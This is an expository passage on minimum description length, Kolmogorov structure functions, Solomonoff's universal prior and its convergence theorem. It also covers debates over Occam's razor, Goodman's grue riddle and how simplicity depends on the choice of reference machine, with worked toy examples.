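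Some choices remain, because C is infinite for many common families, including bell curves with an unrestricted mean, and one still needs a code for choosing between families. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) describes a general framework in which "luckiness functions" take the place of prior probabilities.

### When the shortest code finds the truth

Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover proved in *Minimum Complexity Density Estimation* (1991) that two-part codes eventually identify the true distribution under three conditions. The true distribution must be on the list of hypotheses, which may be infinite if its members can be numbered. The code lengths L(H) must satisfy the Kraft inequality and not depend on the data. The observations must be independent draws from the true distribution. Then, with probability 1, the true distribution gives the shortest total code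 length at every sample size beyond some point.

The information inequality explains most of this. A false hypothesis needs extra bits, on average, to encode each observation, while any advantage from its shorter statement is fixed. If it is 50 bits shorter to state but needs 0.1 more bits per observation, that advantage is gone after about 500 observations. This holds even with infinitely many false hypotheses, because the Kraft inequality implies that all but finitely many of them have long descriptions.

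The theorem does not give the sample size needed, since that depends on the unknown truth. It also requires the truth to be exactly on the list, but a list of formulas with rounded coefficients will usually contain only close approximations. Barron and Cover also showed that the chosen hypothesis converges to the truth if the list contains hypotheses arbitrarily close to it and the code lengths meet a somewhat stricter condition.

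### Structure and randomness in a single string

In 1974, Kolmogorov proposed a way to choose models for a single string without assuming any probabilities. His models are finite sets of strings. A string x can be described using a set S that contains it by giving the shortest program that lists S, which takes K(S) bits, and then the position of x in the list, which takes log₂|S| bits. Here |S| is the number of strings in S. The structure function h(α) is the smallest value of log₂|S| among all sets S that contain x and satisfy K(S) ≤ α.

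Suppose x is a typical sequence of 10,000 tosses of the biased coin, with 2,000 1s. A very short program can list all strings of that length, and x's position in the list takes 10,000 bits to specify. A slightly longer program lists only the strings with exactly 2,000 1s, which reduces the position to 7,213 bits. After that, each bit added to the program shortens the position by only one bit, until the program lists only x and contains the whole string.

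The minimal sufficient statistic is the simplest set for which the two parts together are as short as the shortest program for x. Here it is the set of strings with 2,000 1s. This set captures all the structure in the string, and the string's position in the set is pure noise. In *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, Vereshchagin and Vitányi apply the same division to observations of heavenly bodies, treating the laws of gravity as the meaningful information and the particular parameter settings as accidental.

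They also define a measure of how well a model fits a single string. The randomness deficiency of x in S is log₂|S| − K(x|S), where K(x|S) is the length of the shortest program that produces x given S. A deficiency near zero means that x is a typical member of S, with no further regularity. A string with a 1 at every fifth place also has 2,000 1s, but its deficiency in the same set is more than 7,000 bits, because a very short program can print it. The deficiency can therefore distinguish the coin from the machine, which a code based on the proportion of 1s could not do.

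Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that if we limit how complex a model may be, the model with the shortest two-part code also has nearly the smallest deficiency. This holds for every string, whether or not the true source is among the models. They also proved that the structure function can take almost any shape, so for some strings every good model is nearly as complex as the string itself. Such data have no simple law, even if they compress well.

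### Where a shorter code can mislead

Vitányi and Li studied an ideal form of MDL that measures both parts by Kolmogorov complexity, minimizing K(H) + K(D|H). This can fail because K(D|H) may be small due to regularities in the data that have nothing to do with H. If 10,000 tosses all come up heads, a code built for a fair coin needs 10,000 bits to record them, but a very short program can print them whichever hypothesis it is given. The ideal criterion therefore cannot distinguish a fair coin from one that always lands heads.

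Their remedy is to consider only hypotheses for which the data are typical, meaning that K(D|H) is close to −log₂ P(D|H). The hypothesis must also be typical of the prior, which is automatic if H has prior probability 2^(−K(H)). Under these conditions, the shortest description and the most probable hypothesis roughly coincide. But the method may still choose a false simple hypothesis over a complex true one, treating the difference between them as measurement error. For example, it may favor Kepler's laws over Newton's given Brahe's observations of Mars.

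In practice, nobody can be sure of having found the shortest code. Adriaans and Vitányi, in *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code*, show that a search can find shorter and shorter codes while its models get worse. Suppose a search describes a good model in 150 bits when 100 would do, and the data take another 1,000 bits with that model. It then finds a worse model, described in 100 bits, with which the data take 1,030. The total falls from 1,150 bits to 1,130, so the search switches to the worse model, although the first would have needed a total of only 1,100 if it had been described in 100.

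Adriaans and Vitányi proved that a new model is certain to be better if it reduces the total code length by more than the number of bits wasted in describing the old one, plus a small margin. In general, no program can calculate that waste. They found that a shorter code can also come with a worse model when an ordinary computable code is used to learn a simple string-recognizing machine from examples. The shortest code gives nearly the best model, but there is no way to tell when a search has found it.

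### Mercury's 43 arcseconds

If a law's residuals can be compressed, the data are not typical of the law, and the law is missing something. The most famous example is the orbit of Mercury. Its perihelion, the point closest to the Sun, slowly moves around the Sun. The pull of the other planets accounts for about 530 arcseconds of this motion per century. In 1859 Le Verrier found that the perihelion was moving 38 arcseconds per century faster than that, and Simon Newcomb later corrected the excess to 43.

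An error of 43 arcseconds in the position of Mercury's perihelion puts the planet up to about 24 arcseconds out of place, as seen from the Sun. If observations are accurate to 2 arcseconds, a residual of 10 arcseconds adds 18 bits to the description of one observation. Stating an extra rate of motion between −100 and +100 arcseconds per century, to the nearest arcsecond, takes only 8 bits. Including the extra rate therefore shortens the total description almost at once, and the residuals cannot be noise.

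The saving does not reveal the cause. Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, as he had with Neptune, but this time nobody found one. In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. That explains Mercury's motion with a single number, but it would also make the Moon's closest point to the Earth advance by about 137 extra arcseconds per century, which Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion ruled out.

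In 1915 Albert Einstein derived the excess from general relativity. The extra advance per orbit is 6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²)), where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the long diameter of the orbit and e is its eccentricity. For Mercury this gives 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, or 43.0 per century, without any adjustable number. But general relativity takes far more than 8 bits to state, so Newton's law with an unexplained extra rate is a shorter description of Mercury's orbit alone. Einstein's theory gives the shorter total description only when the data include other phenomena, such as the bending of starlight by the Sun.

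### How much noise hides a formula

In *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2023) asked how much noise it takes before the true formula no longer gives the shortest description. They generated samples of 25 to 400 points from two known formulas, each with two variables ranging from −2 to 2, and added bell-curve noise. They then used the Bayesian machine scientist to search for formulas with shorter descriptions than the true one. Its prior was based on how often each operation appears in a collection of published equations.

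For one of the formulas, they made 40 data sets of 100 points at each noise level. The true formula was the shortest description in all of them until the noise reached about 0.6. Between there and 2, a wrong formula was shorter for some data sets, and above 2, for nearly all of them. From about 3 up, most of the formulas the program found were trivial or very simple, such as a constant.

Comparing the true formula with a constant explains most of this. Let V be the variance of the true formula's values and s the size of the noise. For N points, using the true formula shortens the description of the data by about (N/2) log₂(1 + V/s²) bits. The constant gives a shorter total description when this saving is smaller than the number of extra bits needed to state the formula. In the ten-reading example, V is 33 and stating the slope takes 5 bits, so the constant is better once 5 log₂(1 + 33/s²)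 falls below 5, which happens when s exceeds 5.7. With 40 readings over the same range, it is worth using one more bit for the slope, and the limit rises to about 12.

For large samples, the threshold that Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues derive is approximately

s = √( V N / (2Δ + (k − 1) ln N) ),

where k is the number of parameters in the true formula and Δ is how much longer the formula is to state than a constant, before counting its parameters. Δ is in natural units, each worth 1.44 bits. This is an upper limit, since some other wrong formula may win at a lower noise level, but it was close to the thresholds in the experiments. It grows without bound as N increases, in agreement with Barron and Cover.

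The shortest formula predicts as well as the true one except when the noise is near the threshold. Well below the threshold, the shortest formula is the true one, and its prediction errors are no larger than the noise. Well above it, the shortest formula is wrong, but the noise is much larger than the difference between its predictions and those of the true formula. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo add that, near the threshold, many formulas that disagree with one another have almost the same description length, and that real data sets are usually like this.

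Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues conclude that no method can find the true formula above the threshold. This holds when only the data and the assumed prior are available. A prior that gave the true formula a higher probability would raise the threshold for that formula. Evidence from elsewhere could also raise it, as the Moon's motion did for theories about Mercury. Desmond found the same limit in astrophysics, where artificial data made from a known law of galaxy dynamics also favoured other formulas.

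Cabanas-Tirapu, Cobo-Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Integral Bayesian symbolic regression for optimal discovery of governing equations*, extended the work to differential equations, which state how fast a quantity changes. Estimating rates of change from noisy readings magnifies the noise, so even low noise hides the true equation. Smoothing the estimates helps when the noise is high, but can hurt when it is low, because the data then look more precise than they are and the method fits the errors. They instead solved each candidate equation numerically and compared the solution with the raw readings. In tests on equations for population growth and for predators and prey, this let them identify the true equation at much higher noise levels.

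Programs can fail far below the threshold because they do not find the right formula among the many candidates. According to *Bayesian Symbolic Regression via Posterior Sampling* (2025), adding even 1% noise to a standard set of physics formulas drastically reduces the performance of most symbolic regression programs. *Sample Complexity of Scientific Discovery* (2026) makes the general point that a formula may be very hard to search for even when learning it takes little data.

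## Solomonoff's universal prior and what it guarantees

The MDL principle chooses one hypothesis from a list drawn up beforehand, and Barron and Cover's theorem applies only if the true distribution is on that list. In 1964 Solomonoff proposed a list of every computable hypothesis and a way to predict from all of them at once. Every program that outputs the data so far contributes to the prediction, with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length. According to Li and Vitanyi, using this universal prior in place of a problem's actual prior, which is usually unknown, gives nearly as good results, provided the actual prior is computable.

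### Feeding random bits to a computer

The construction uses a monotone machine, a computer that reads its program and writes its output one bit at a time and never erases output. The program need not halt. A program for π, for example, can print digits forever, so it needs no instruction for where to stop. The machine must also be universal, like the reference machine for Kolmogorov complexity.

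Now let fair coin flips supply the program. The universal prior of a string x, written M(x), is the probability that the machine's output begins with x. Coin flips start with a particular program p of |p| bits with probability 2^(−|p|), so

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over the minimal programs for x. A program is minimal if its output begins with x and no shorter beginning of the program is enough to produce x. Without this condition, the sum would count the same coin flips repeatedly, because a program for x remains one whatever bits follow it. On ordinary computers, whose programs do not mark their own ends, a similar sum is infinite. Solomonoff used correction factors to deal with this, and Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin made the theory rigorous around 1970.

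Prediction then takes one division. After the data x, the probability that the next bit is b is

M(b|x) = M(xb) / M(x).

Short programs contribute most to these sums. Li and Vitanyi prove, for a version of the prior in which programs halt, that −log₂ of the sum equals the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) to within a constant. So if many long programs together give a string a high prior probability, the string also has a short program.

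### A machine with five programs

Suppose a toy machine accepts only the five programs below. The percentages are each program's share of the total weight, before any data and after 3, 4 and 8 bits of the sequence 00010001…

| Program | Output | At the start | After 000 | After 0001 | After 00010001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0000… | 25% | 67% | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 0101… | 12.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
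| 0110 | 00010001… | 6.25% | 17% | 67% | 97% |
| 0111 | 1111… | 6.25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, then any bits | a copy of those bits | 50% | 17% | 33% | 3% |
| *Probability that the next bit is 1* | | 31% | 25% | 17% | 1.5% |

The last program copies the rest of its input to its output. When the input is coin flips, the output is too, so the program amounts to the hypothesis of a fair coin.

After 000, the minimal programs are 00, 0110 and 1000, so M(000) = 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16 = 3/8. The all-zeros program supplies two-thirds of this, but the 1 in fourth place rules it out, leaving only the repeating program and the copying program. The repeating program still contributes 1/16, while the copying program's contribution halves with each new bit because it needs n + 1 bits to produce n bits of output. After eight bits, the repeating program has 97% of the weight.

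### Dominance and the regret bound

A universal machine can read a code for another monotone machine, i, and then imitate that machine on the remaining coin flips. Machine i turns coin flips into output with certain probabilities, so it acts as a source of data, μ_i. If w(i) is the probability that the flips begin with a code for machine i, then

M(x) = Σ w(i) μ_i(x).

In other words, M is a weighted average of all the sources that any machine can produce from coin flips. None of the terms is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them:

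M(x) ≥ w(i) μ_i(x) for every string x.

This property is called dominance. Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ_i(x) − log₂ w(i).

The left side is the code length of x under M, and the first term on the right is its code length under source i. The difference is the regret of M relative to source i, and it is at most −log₂ w(i). The whole right side is the length of a two-part code that first specifies source i and then encodes x using it, so M's code is at least as short as the best such code.

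Sterkenburg explains in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) that the bound holds for every finite sequence, whatever produced it. In the toy case, the repeating program has weight 1/16 and predicts its own sequence perfectly, so the regret cannot exceed 4 bits. It reaches 3.96 bits after the first eight bits of data, and the rest of the infinite sequence adds less than 0.05 bits. For a source with weight 2^(−1,000), the regret is at most 1,000 bits, which averages to at most a thousandth of a bit per observation over a million observations.

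### Solomonoff's convergence theorem

Suppose now that a computable source μ really does produce the data. Let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities, and let S_n be the expected squared difference, after n bits, between M's probability for a 0 and the true one. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that

Σ S_n ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K(μ) ≈ 0.35 K(μ),

apart from a constant that depends on the reference machine.

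The proof combines the regret bound with Pinsker's inequality. The expected regret relative to μ is the sum of the extra bits that M needs on average at each step, and it is at most K(μ). Pinsker's inequality implies that an error of d in a probability adds at least about 2.9d² extra bits on average. Since the expected total of extra bits is limited, so is the expected total of the squared errors.

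If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, the expected squared errors add up to at most about 347. Over an infinite sequence, the expected number of steps at which M misses the true probability by 0.1 or more is therefore at most about 34,700. The theorem does not limit when these steps occur. Li and Vitanyi conclude that the expected squared error shrinks faster than 1/n, but a finite total does not imply this. If the expected squared error were 1/k² at step 2^k and zero at all other steps, the total would be only about 1.64, yet at step 1,024 the expected squared error would be about ten times 1/n.

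*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses dominance to derive a simpler bound for deterministic sequences. Suppose we always predict the bit to which M assigns the higher probability. Each time we are wrong, M gave the correct bit a probability of at most 1/2, so M(x) falls by at least half. But M(x) can never fall below 2^(−|p|), where p is a program for the sequence. We therefore make at most |p| mistakes, or at most 1,000 for a law with a 1,000-bit program, however long the sequence.

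Leike also points out that M's probability for the correct next bit approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function does. One reason is that there are always rival programs that follow the pattern and then depart from it. An instruction to change at step 1,000,000 adds few bits to a program, so noticeable doubt remains when that step arrives.

Unlike some simpler methods, M can also become confident of a general law. After a million black ravens and no others, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 0.999999 that the next raven will be black. But it gives only about 1/2 that the next million will all be black, and zero that all ravens ever will be. If the true source produces only black ravens, M's probability for "all ravens are black" approaches 1. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, count solving this "confirmation problem" among the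 theory's successes.

### What the theorem assumes

The source must be computable, meaning that a program can calculate its probabilities. It may be random, so the premise covers a planet that obeys Newton's law and an astronomer whose errors follow a bell curve. M can sometimes predict well even when this premise fails. Leike considers a coin whose bias is a number that no program can calculate. M assigns probability zero to the hypothesis that the long-run frequency of heads is exactly that number. Its forecasts are still accurate at all but a vanishing share of the tosses, because computable biases come arbitrarily close to the true one.

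The data must form a single sequence that continues without limit. Unlike Barron and Cover's theorem, Solomonoff's does not require independent observations, so it can apply to a planet's daily positions, each of which depends on the one before. But the guarantee is uninformative for short sequences. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, the theorem limits the total squared error to 347, but the squared errors of the first 300 predictions cannot add up to more than 300 anyway. The theorem also covers only the next symbols of the same sequence, and M's forecasts can converge to the true ones without identifying the process that produced the data.

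The predictor needs unlimited computation. We can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−|p|) whenever a minimal program p produces x. The running total eventually comes as close to M(x) as we like, but in general no program can calculate how close the total is at a given time.

### Why M is a semimeasure

Some programs print a few bits and then compute forever without printing anything more. Suppose the toy program 0111 prints 00 and then falls silent in this way, instead of printing 1s. M(00) is then 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16 + 1/8 = 1/2, while M(000) + M(001) is only 7/16. The missing 1/16 belongs to the silent program, which outputs neither continuation. In a true probability distribution, the probabilities of the two continuations would add up to the probability of 00. A function that satisfies only

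M(x0) + M(x1) ≤ M(x), with a total of at most 1,

is a semimeasure.

We cannot simply leave out the silent programs, because no general method can distinguish a program that has stopped printing from one that is merely slow. For the same kind of reason, no program can list all computable probability distributions and nothing else. Li and Vitanyi show that a program can, however, list exactly the semimeasures that can be approximated from below. It goes through every program that outputs rising lower bounds, and ignores that program's further output as soon as the bounds would break the rules for a semimeasure. Each program then yields a semimeasure, and the list includes every semimeasure that can be approximated from below.

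A weighted average of everything on this list can be approximated from below, so it is on the list too. The enlarged class therefore contains a member that dominates all the others, whereas no computable distribution dominates all computable distributions. Solomonoff also described a way to rescale M so that its probabilities sum to one, but the rescaled version can no longer be approximated from below.

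### Putnam's diagonal argument

The regret bound suggests a way to avoid assuming that nature is computable. M does nearly as well as any computable forecaster on every sequence, including those with no computable source. If every forecasting method that people can design is computable, then M succeeds whenever any possible method does. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, found this the most attractive reading of the theory and compared it to Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which also aims to show that induction works if any method does. But M is not computable, so by the same standard it is not a possible method.

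The philosopher Hilary Putnam had described this conflict in 1963, when he criticized Rudolf Carnap's attempt to define by a formal rule how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Putnam proved that no computable method eventually learns every computable pattern. Sterkenburg's version of the proof starts with any computable predictor and builds a sequence against it. Each new bit is one to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor loses at least one bit at every step, while a program for the sequence loses none.

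The toy machine is computable, so the argument applies to it. It initially assigns 1 a probability of 31%, so the sequence begins with 1. It then assigns a second 1 a probability of 60%, so the next bit is 0. Only the copying program can produce a sequence that starts with 10, so from then on both bits have a probability of 1/2, and we can choose 0 every time. The result is 10000…, a very simple pattern that the toy machine never learns.

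M seems to avoid this because it belongs to a class with a weaker requirement than computability and dominates everything in that class. Sterkenburg (2026) replies that the weaker requirement holds for M(x) but not for the predictions, which are ratios of M(x1) to M(x). As the computation goes on, the lower bounds on both numbers rise, so their ratio can rise or fall.

A second diagonal argument proves that the predictions cannot be approximated from below. If they could, an algorithm could write 1s until the approximation showed that M gives the next 1 a probability above 1/2, then write a 0, and repeat these steps forever. Each run of 1s must end, because an endless run would be a computable pattern and M's probability for the next 1 would eventually exceed 1/2. The resulting sequence would be computable, yet M would give more than 1/2 to the wrong bit infinitely often, which contradicts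 the convergence theorem.

One can still calculate a series of values that converges to M's prediction, but each value is not guaranteed to be better than the one before. Counting every predictor of this kind as a possible method does not help, because Putnam's original argument then works again, with a predictor that has access to the answers to the halting problem. Similar arguments defeat every further weakening of the same type.

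A forecaster has to stop the calculation and announce a number. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the procedure is a computable predictor and will fail on some simple patterns. If no computable rule does, M cannot be calculated in practice. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that different computable approximations need not converge to the same forecasts. In *Universal prediction* (2018), Sterkenburg had already given up the reading he favoured in 2016 and concluded that Solomonoff's definition does not provide a universal prediction method.

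One could drop the computability requirement and keep only the convergence theorem. Sterkenburg sees little reason to use M in that case, because an average over all computable distributions would also converge and would give proper probabilities instead of a semimeasure.

### The dispute over Occam's razor

David Hume asked in the eighteenth century what justifies drawing conclusions from experience about things we have not observed. Supporters of Solomonoff's theory see it as a solution, or most of one, to this problem of induction. Li and Vitanyi credit the theory with combining two old principles. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the facts. His follower Lucretius gave the example of a dead man seen from far away. The man may have died by the sword, from cold, from illness or from poison, so we must name every possible cause to be sure of naming the right one. Occam's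 razor, the second principle, recommends the simplest explanation. The universal prior keeps every program that fits the data and gives the short ones more weight, and the convergence theorem guarantees that the resulting forecasts are good.

Rathmanner and Hutter go further and argue that the problem of formalizing optimal inductive inference is solved. They regard prediction as the goal, because decisions depend on future observations and scientists often revise or overturn their models. On that view, it matters little that M never settles on one law. *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011) describes science as "the application of Ockham's razor", on the grounds that simple explanations are more likely to predict correctly.

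Sterkenburg (2016) objects to the step from the theorem to Occam's razor. In his reconstruction, the argument is that Solomonoff's predictors favour simplicity and are reliable in essentially every case, so predictors that favour simplicity are reliable. He replies with a theorem by Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter, who proved that the predictors obtained by feeding coin flips to universal machines are exactly the weighted averages over all sources that can be approximated from below, with weights that can also be approximated from below. "Favours simplicity" then means only "assumes that the source is of this kind". "Reliable in essentially every case" means "reliable if the source is of this kind", so the conclusion repeats the assumption.

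The proof of the regret bound supports him, since it does not depend on program length. It works for any list of sources and requires only that the true source has a weight above zero. If we swap the weights of the all-zeros program and the repeating program in the toy machine, the regret bound for the repeating sequence falls from 4 bits to 2, and the bound for the all-zeros sequence rises from 2 bits to 4. The forecasts still converge for both sequences. Dominance guarantees success, and Sterkenburg (2026) says it is unclear what Occam's razor adds.

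The weights affect how quickly M learns. A source with a short program has a small K(μ), so the theorem's upper limit on M's errors is lower for it than for a source that needs a long program. Some sources must also get more weight than others, because infinitely many positive weights cannot all be equal if they add up to at most 1. But the theorem does not require the large weights to go to the short programs, and which programs are short depends partly on the reference machine.

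Recommending Occam's razor requires the further assumption that the sources we meet in nature tend to have short programs on the machine we use. The success of Kepler's and Newton's laws is evidence for this assumption, but expecting the next law to be simple because earlier ones were is itself an induction.

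## How simplicity depends on the choice of language

The invariance theorem limits how much the complexity of a string can differ between two reference machines, but only if we choose the machines before the string. Sterkenburg notes that the difference "can be literally anything" if we fix the string first and then choose the second machine.

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller constructs an extreme case from an ordinary universal computer and a string of a million coin flips. A second computer prints this string when its program is 0. If the program starts with 1, the second computer drops the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary computer would. It is universal because it can run any of the ordinary computer's programs with one extra bit added. But on this machine, the random string has a complexity of 1 bit and a prior probability of more than one half.

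### A machine that prefers a wrong law

The same construction works for the planetary periods. Let P(a) be the product (a − 0.3871)(a − 0.7233)…(a − 30.070), with one factor for each of the eight planets' distances, and consider the formula

T = a^(3/2) + P(a)/10,000.

P(a) is zero at each planet's distance, so the formula gives the same eight periods as Kepler's third law, but it fails elsewhere. For Ceres, at 2.766 AU, Kepler's law gives the correct period of 4.60 years, while the new formula gives 12.5 years.

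In the notation used earlier for Kepler's law, the wrong formula needs about a dozen symbols, even if one symbol means "multiply over all the planets" and another means 10,000. We can modify the machine so that the single bit 0 stands for the wrong formula, and a 1 in front of any other formula means "read the rest as usual". The totals below include 8 to 16 bits for correcting the predictions.

| | Kepler's law | Wrong formula |
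|---|---|---|
| Ordinary machine | 23 to 36 bits | 44 to 64 bits |
| Modified machine | 24 to 37 bits | 9 to 17 bits |

On the modified machine, the wrong formula is 15 to 20 bits shorter than Kepler's law, so a prior based on program length gives it between thirty thousand and a million times as much weight.

A formula that fits the data badly can still give a shorter description than one that fits well, if the language favors it. T = a² is wrong for every planet except the Earth, so correcting its predictions takes about as many bits as the 101 needed to list the periods. But if the machine encodes T = a² in one bit and accepts other formulas only after a hundred 1s, describing the periods takes about 102 bits with T = a² and at least 123 with Kepler's law.

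### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the same difficulty in the middle of the twentieth century. He called an object "grue" if someone examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first hypothesis predicts that the next emerald first examined after that date will be green, while the second predicts that it will be blue.

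In a language that starts with "green" and "blue", "grue" is more complicated than "green" because its definition mentions a date. Goodman pointed out that the reverse holds in a language that starts with "grue" and a second invented word, "bleen", which swaps blue and green in the definition of "grue". In that language, an object is green if it is grue and examined before the date, or bleen and not examined before it.

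The riddle can be restated in terms of description length. If 0 stands for a green emerald and 1 for a blue one, and the change comes after the thousandth emerald, "all green" is the sequence 0000… and "all grue" is a thousand 0s followed by 1s forever. On an ordinary machine, the program for the second sequence has to include the number 1,000 and an instruction to switch. If these add 20 bits, "all grue" gets about a millionth of the weight of "all green".

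We can now attach a device that reverses every bit of the machine's output after the thousandth. The result is still a universal machine, but every program that used to print the green sequence now prints the grue one, and vice versa. The two sequences therefore swap program lengths and prior probabilities. After a thousand green emeralds, "all green" has a millionth of the weight of "all grue". Program length breaks the tie between the hypotheses only once someone has chosen a machine, and choosing between these two machines amounts to choosing between "green" and "grue".

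No machine can have a shorter program for "grue" than for "all green" for every possible date. If the program for "all green" has L bits, the Kraft inequality implies that there are fewer than 2^L shorter programs, so "grue" can have a shorter program for fewer than 2^L dates. However, this argument doesn't favor green, because it applies equally to "all grue" on the altered machine, where only a limited number of departures from "all grue" can have shorter programs.

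Counting hypotheses instead of bits does not remove the dependence on language either. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider functions from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19. Suppose 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The obvious guess is f(x) = x, which maps 0 to 0, but f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits as well and maps 0 to 9. In statistical learning theory, the recommended way to avoid fitting accidents in the data is to choose from a small class of functions. The first function belongs to the class of 361 straight lines, and the second belongs to an equally small class, the cubics that start with x³ − 4x². The theory does not determine which class to use.

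### Waiting for more data

The usual reply is that the constant stops mattering with enough data. This is true of the modified machine for planetary periods, as long as nobody modifies it again. Correcting the wrong formula's prediction for Ceres takes at least ten bits, compared with one bit for Kepler's law. After two or three asteroids, the wrong formula no longer gives the shorter description.

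The constant can be much larger between real programming languages. A 12.5-kilobyte compiler is 100,000 bits long. That is small compared with the nine million bits of periods that Kepler's law replaces in the table of asteroids. But it is far more than the 65 to 78 bits the law saves on the eight planets, so the invariance theorem guarantees nothing useful for a table that small.

Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any continuation of short data, one can choose a machine that predicts it. They propose putting everything we already know in front of the new data, which makes the whole sequence long. This works against a machine chosen without regard to that knowledge, but not against one built afterwards. For example, a longer product, with a factor for every known asteroid, would give a wrong formula that fits them all, and the date in the definition of "grue" can always be set to tomorrow.

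If a computable source produces the data, the convergence theorem applies to every universal prior, so the forecasts of any two converge to each other as the data grow. Without that assumption, Sterkenburg says, there are sequences on which the forecasts never converge, although the code lengths per symbol still do.

*Realism about the external world* (2026), which discusses a philosophical theory built on universal priors, counts something as a prediction only if it holds for every universal machine. Under this rule, the choice of machine doesn't affect the predictions, but we can't predict anything about the next emerald, however many we have seen.

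### The search for a natural machine

Müller's computer with a million random bits built in looks unnatural, and he tried to turn that impression into a definition. His computer can emulate the ordinary one with a single extra bit, but the ordinary one needs about a million bits to emulate his. Perhaps natural machines are the ones that other machines can emulate with few extra bits.

To make this exact, Müller defined a random walk among universal computers. After reading one bit of input, a computer responds to the rest as some computer, usually a different one, would respond from the start. The walk moves to that computer, which reads another random bit, and so on, excluding any bit that would lead to a non-universal computer. If the share of time the walk spent at each computer approached a fixed value, that value would measure how natural the computer was. Averaging over all computers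 would then give every string a probability that did not depend on the choice of computer.

Müller proved that the walk does not settle down. He constructed an endless series of universal computers in which the i-th leads to the next with probability 1 − 2^(−i). The product of these probabilities is about 0.29, so a walk that starts at the first computer has at least about a 29% chance of following the series forever. He compares the series to a computer virus, because each member mostly emulates slightly modified copies of itself.

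The walk does settle on some smaller collections of computers, but there is no unique natural collection. Müller showed that any computable relabelling of the output strings turns one suitable collection into another, with the same probabilities for the corresponding computers. The device that reverses bits after the thousandth emerald is a relabelling of this kind. The ordinary machine and the altered machine need exactly the same number of bits to emulate each other. Comparing ease of emulation can therefore identify the computer with a million random bits, but cannot distinguish a green machine from a grue one.

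Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constant must fail. He points out that physicists who record the state of a gas as a string of bits can put the positions or the velocities first, and nothing in the theory of computation makes either format correct. His argument is convincing for any criterion based only on how machines emulate one another. It does not apply to a criterion based on how hard a machine is to build, but such a criterion would rely on physical facts that we know by induction. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter called formally identifying natural universal machines the most important open problem on his list and probably the hardest.

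### Choosing the language by its record

Goodman's solution was to prefer words with a history of successful predictions. People have made such predictions with "green" for centuries, and nobody has used "grue". One could choose a programming language on the same grounds. But every successful prediction made with "green" before the date in the definition would also have succeeded with "grue".

Ebtekar and colleagues prove a general version of this objection. Suppose there are many problems, each with an unknown function from n inputs to k possible outputs, and we have learned the first few functions completely. Among all the ways the remaining functions could turn out, each of the k^n possible functions comes next equally often. Unless we assume something about how the problems are related, a language that worked on the earlier problems has no advantage on the next.

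Ebtekar and colleagues apply this to evolution with a population of creatures, each born with a fixed function that maps every whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. On the first three days the creatures face the inputs 4, 8 and 11, and only those that return the input unchanged survive. If all functions are equally common at the start, each survivor has a 1 in 19 chance of surviving a new input on the fourth day, which is no better than guessing. Selection can strengthen an inductive bias (a tendency to prefer some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well), but the bias has to be present in the starting population. They suggest that it was present in nature, because molecules can form simple computing machines, which makes functions with simple circuits more common.

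The counting argument shows only that a language's past success cannot be the original justification for choosing it. It does not show that a language with a good record will fail, because it treats all combinations of functions alike, an assumption nobody has to accept about the world.

Ebtekar and colleagues therefore favour hypotheses that are accessible from an "information vantage point", meaning all the information the predictor already has, instead of seeking an absolute standard of simplicity. For example, someone who has memorized *Hamlet* can specify it by its title, while someone without a copy needs the whole text. Their reference machine has access to all of the predictor's information. They prove that another predictor can do better than Solomonoff's method on this machine only to the extent that that predictor's code contains further information about the data.

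This is a reasonable answer for someone who wants to know which machine to use now. We have no short way to specify the wrong formula for the planets, so we should not assign it a one-bit code. But the answer depends on who is asking. Someone whose language had "grue" as a basic word could state the grue hypothesis briefly, and the theorem would give them no reason to abandon it until an emerald they expected to be blue turned out to be green.

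### Neth's dilemma

Even the long-run agreement between machines depends on predictors that no computer can run. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that two standard defences of the theory therefore conflict. Defenders answer the objection that the choice of machine is arbitrary by saying that different universal priors converge with more data. They also say that we can use computable approximations, since the priors themselves are uncomputable. But these approximations need not converge, so anyone who relies on them cannot use convergence to answer the objection about arbitrariness.

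The five-program toy machine from the previous section, which never learns the sequence 10000…, gives an easy example. A second version of the machine splits the program 0111 into 01110, which prints 1s as before, and 01111, which prints 10000…. After ten bits of the sequence, the second version gives the next 0 a probability above 99%, while the first gives it 50% and always will. Both versions are computable and could serve as crude approximations to a universal prior.

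The first version gives the infinite sequence 10000… probability zero, but the second gives it a positive probability. A user of the first version therefore cannot restore agreement by objecting that the sequence is certain not to occur.

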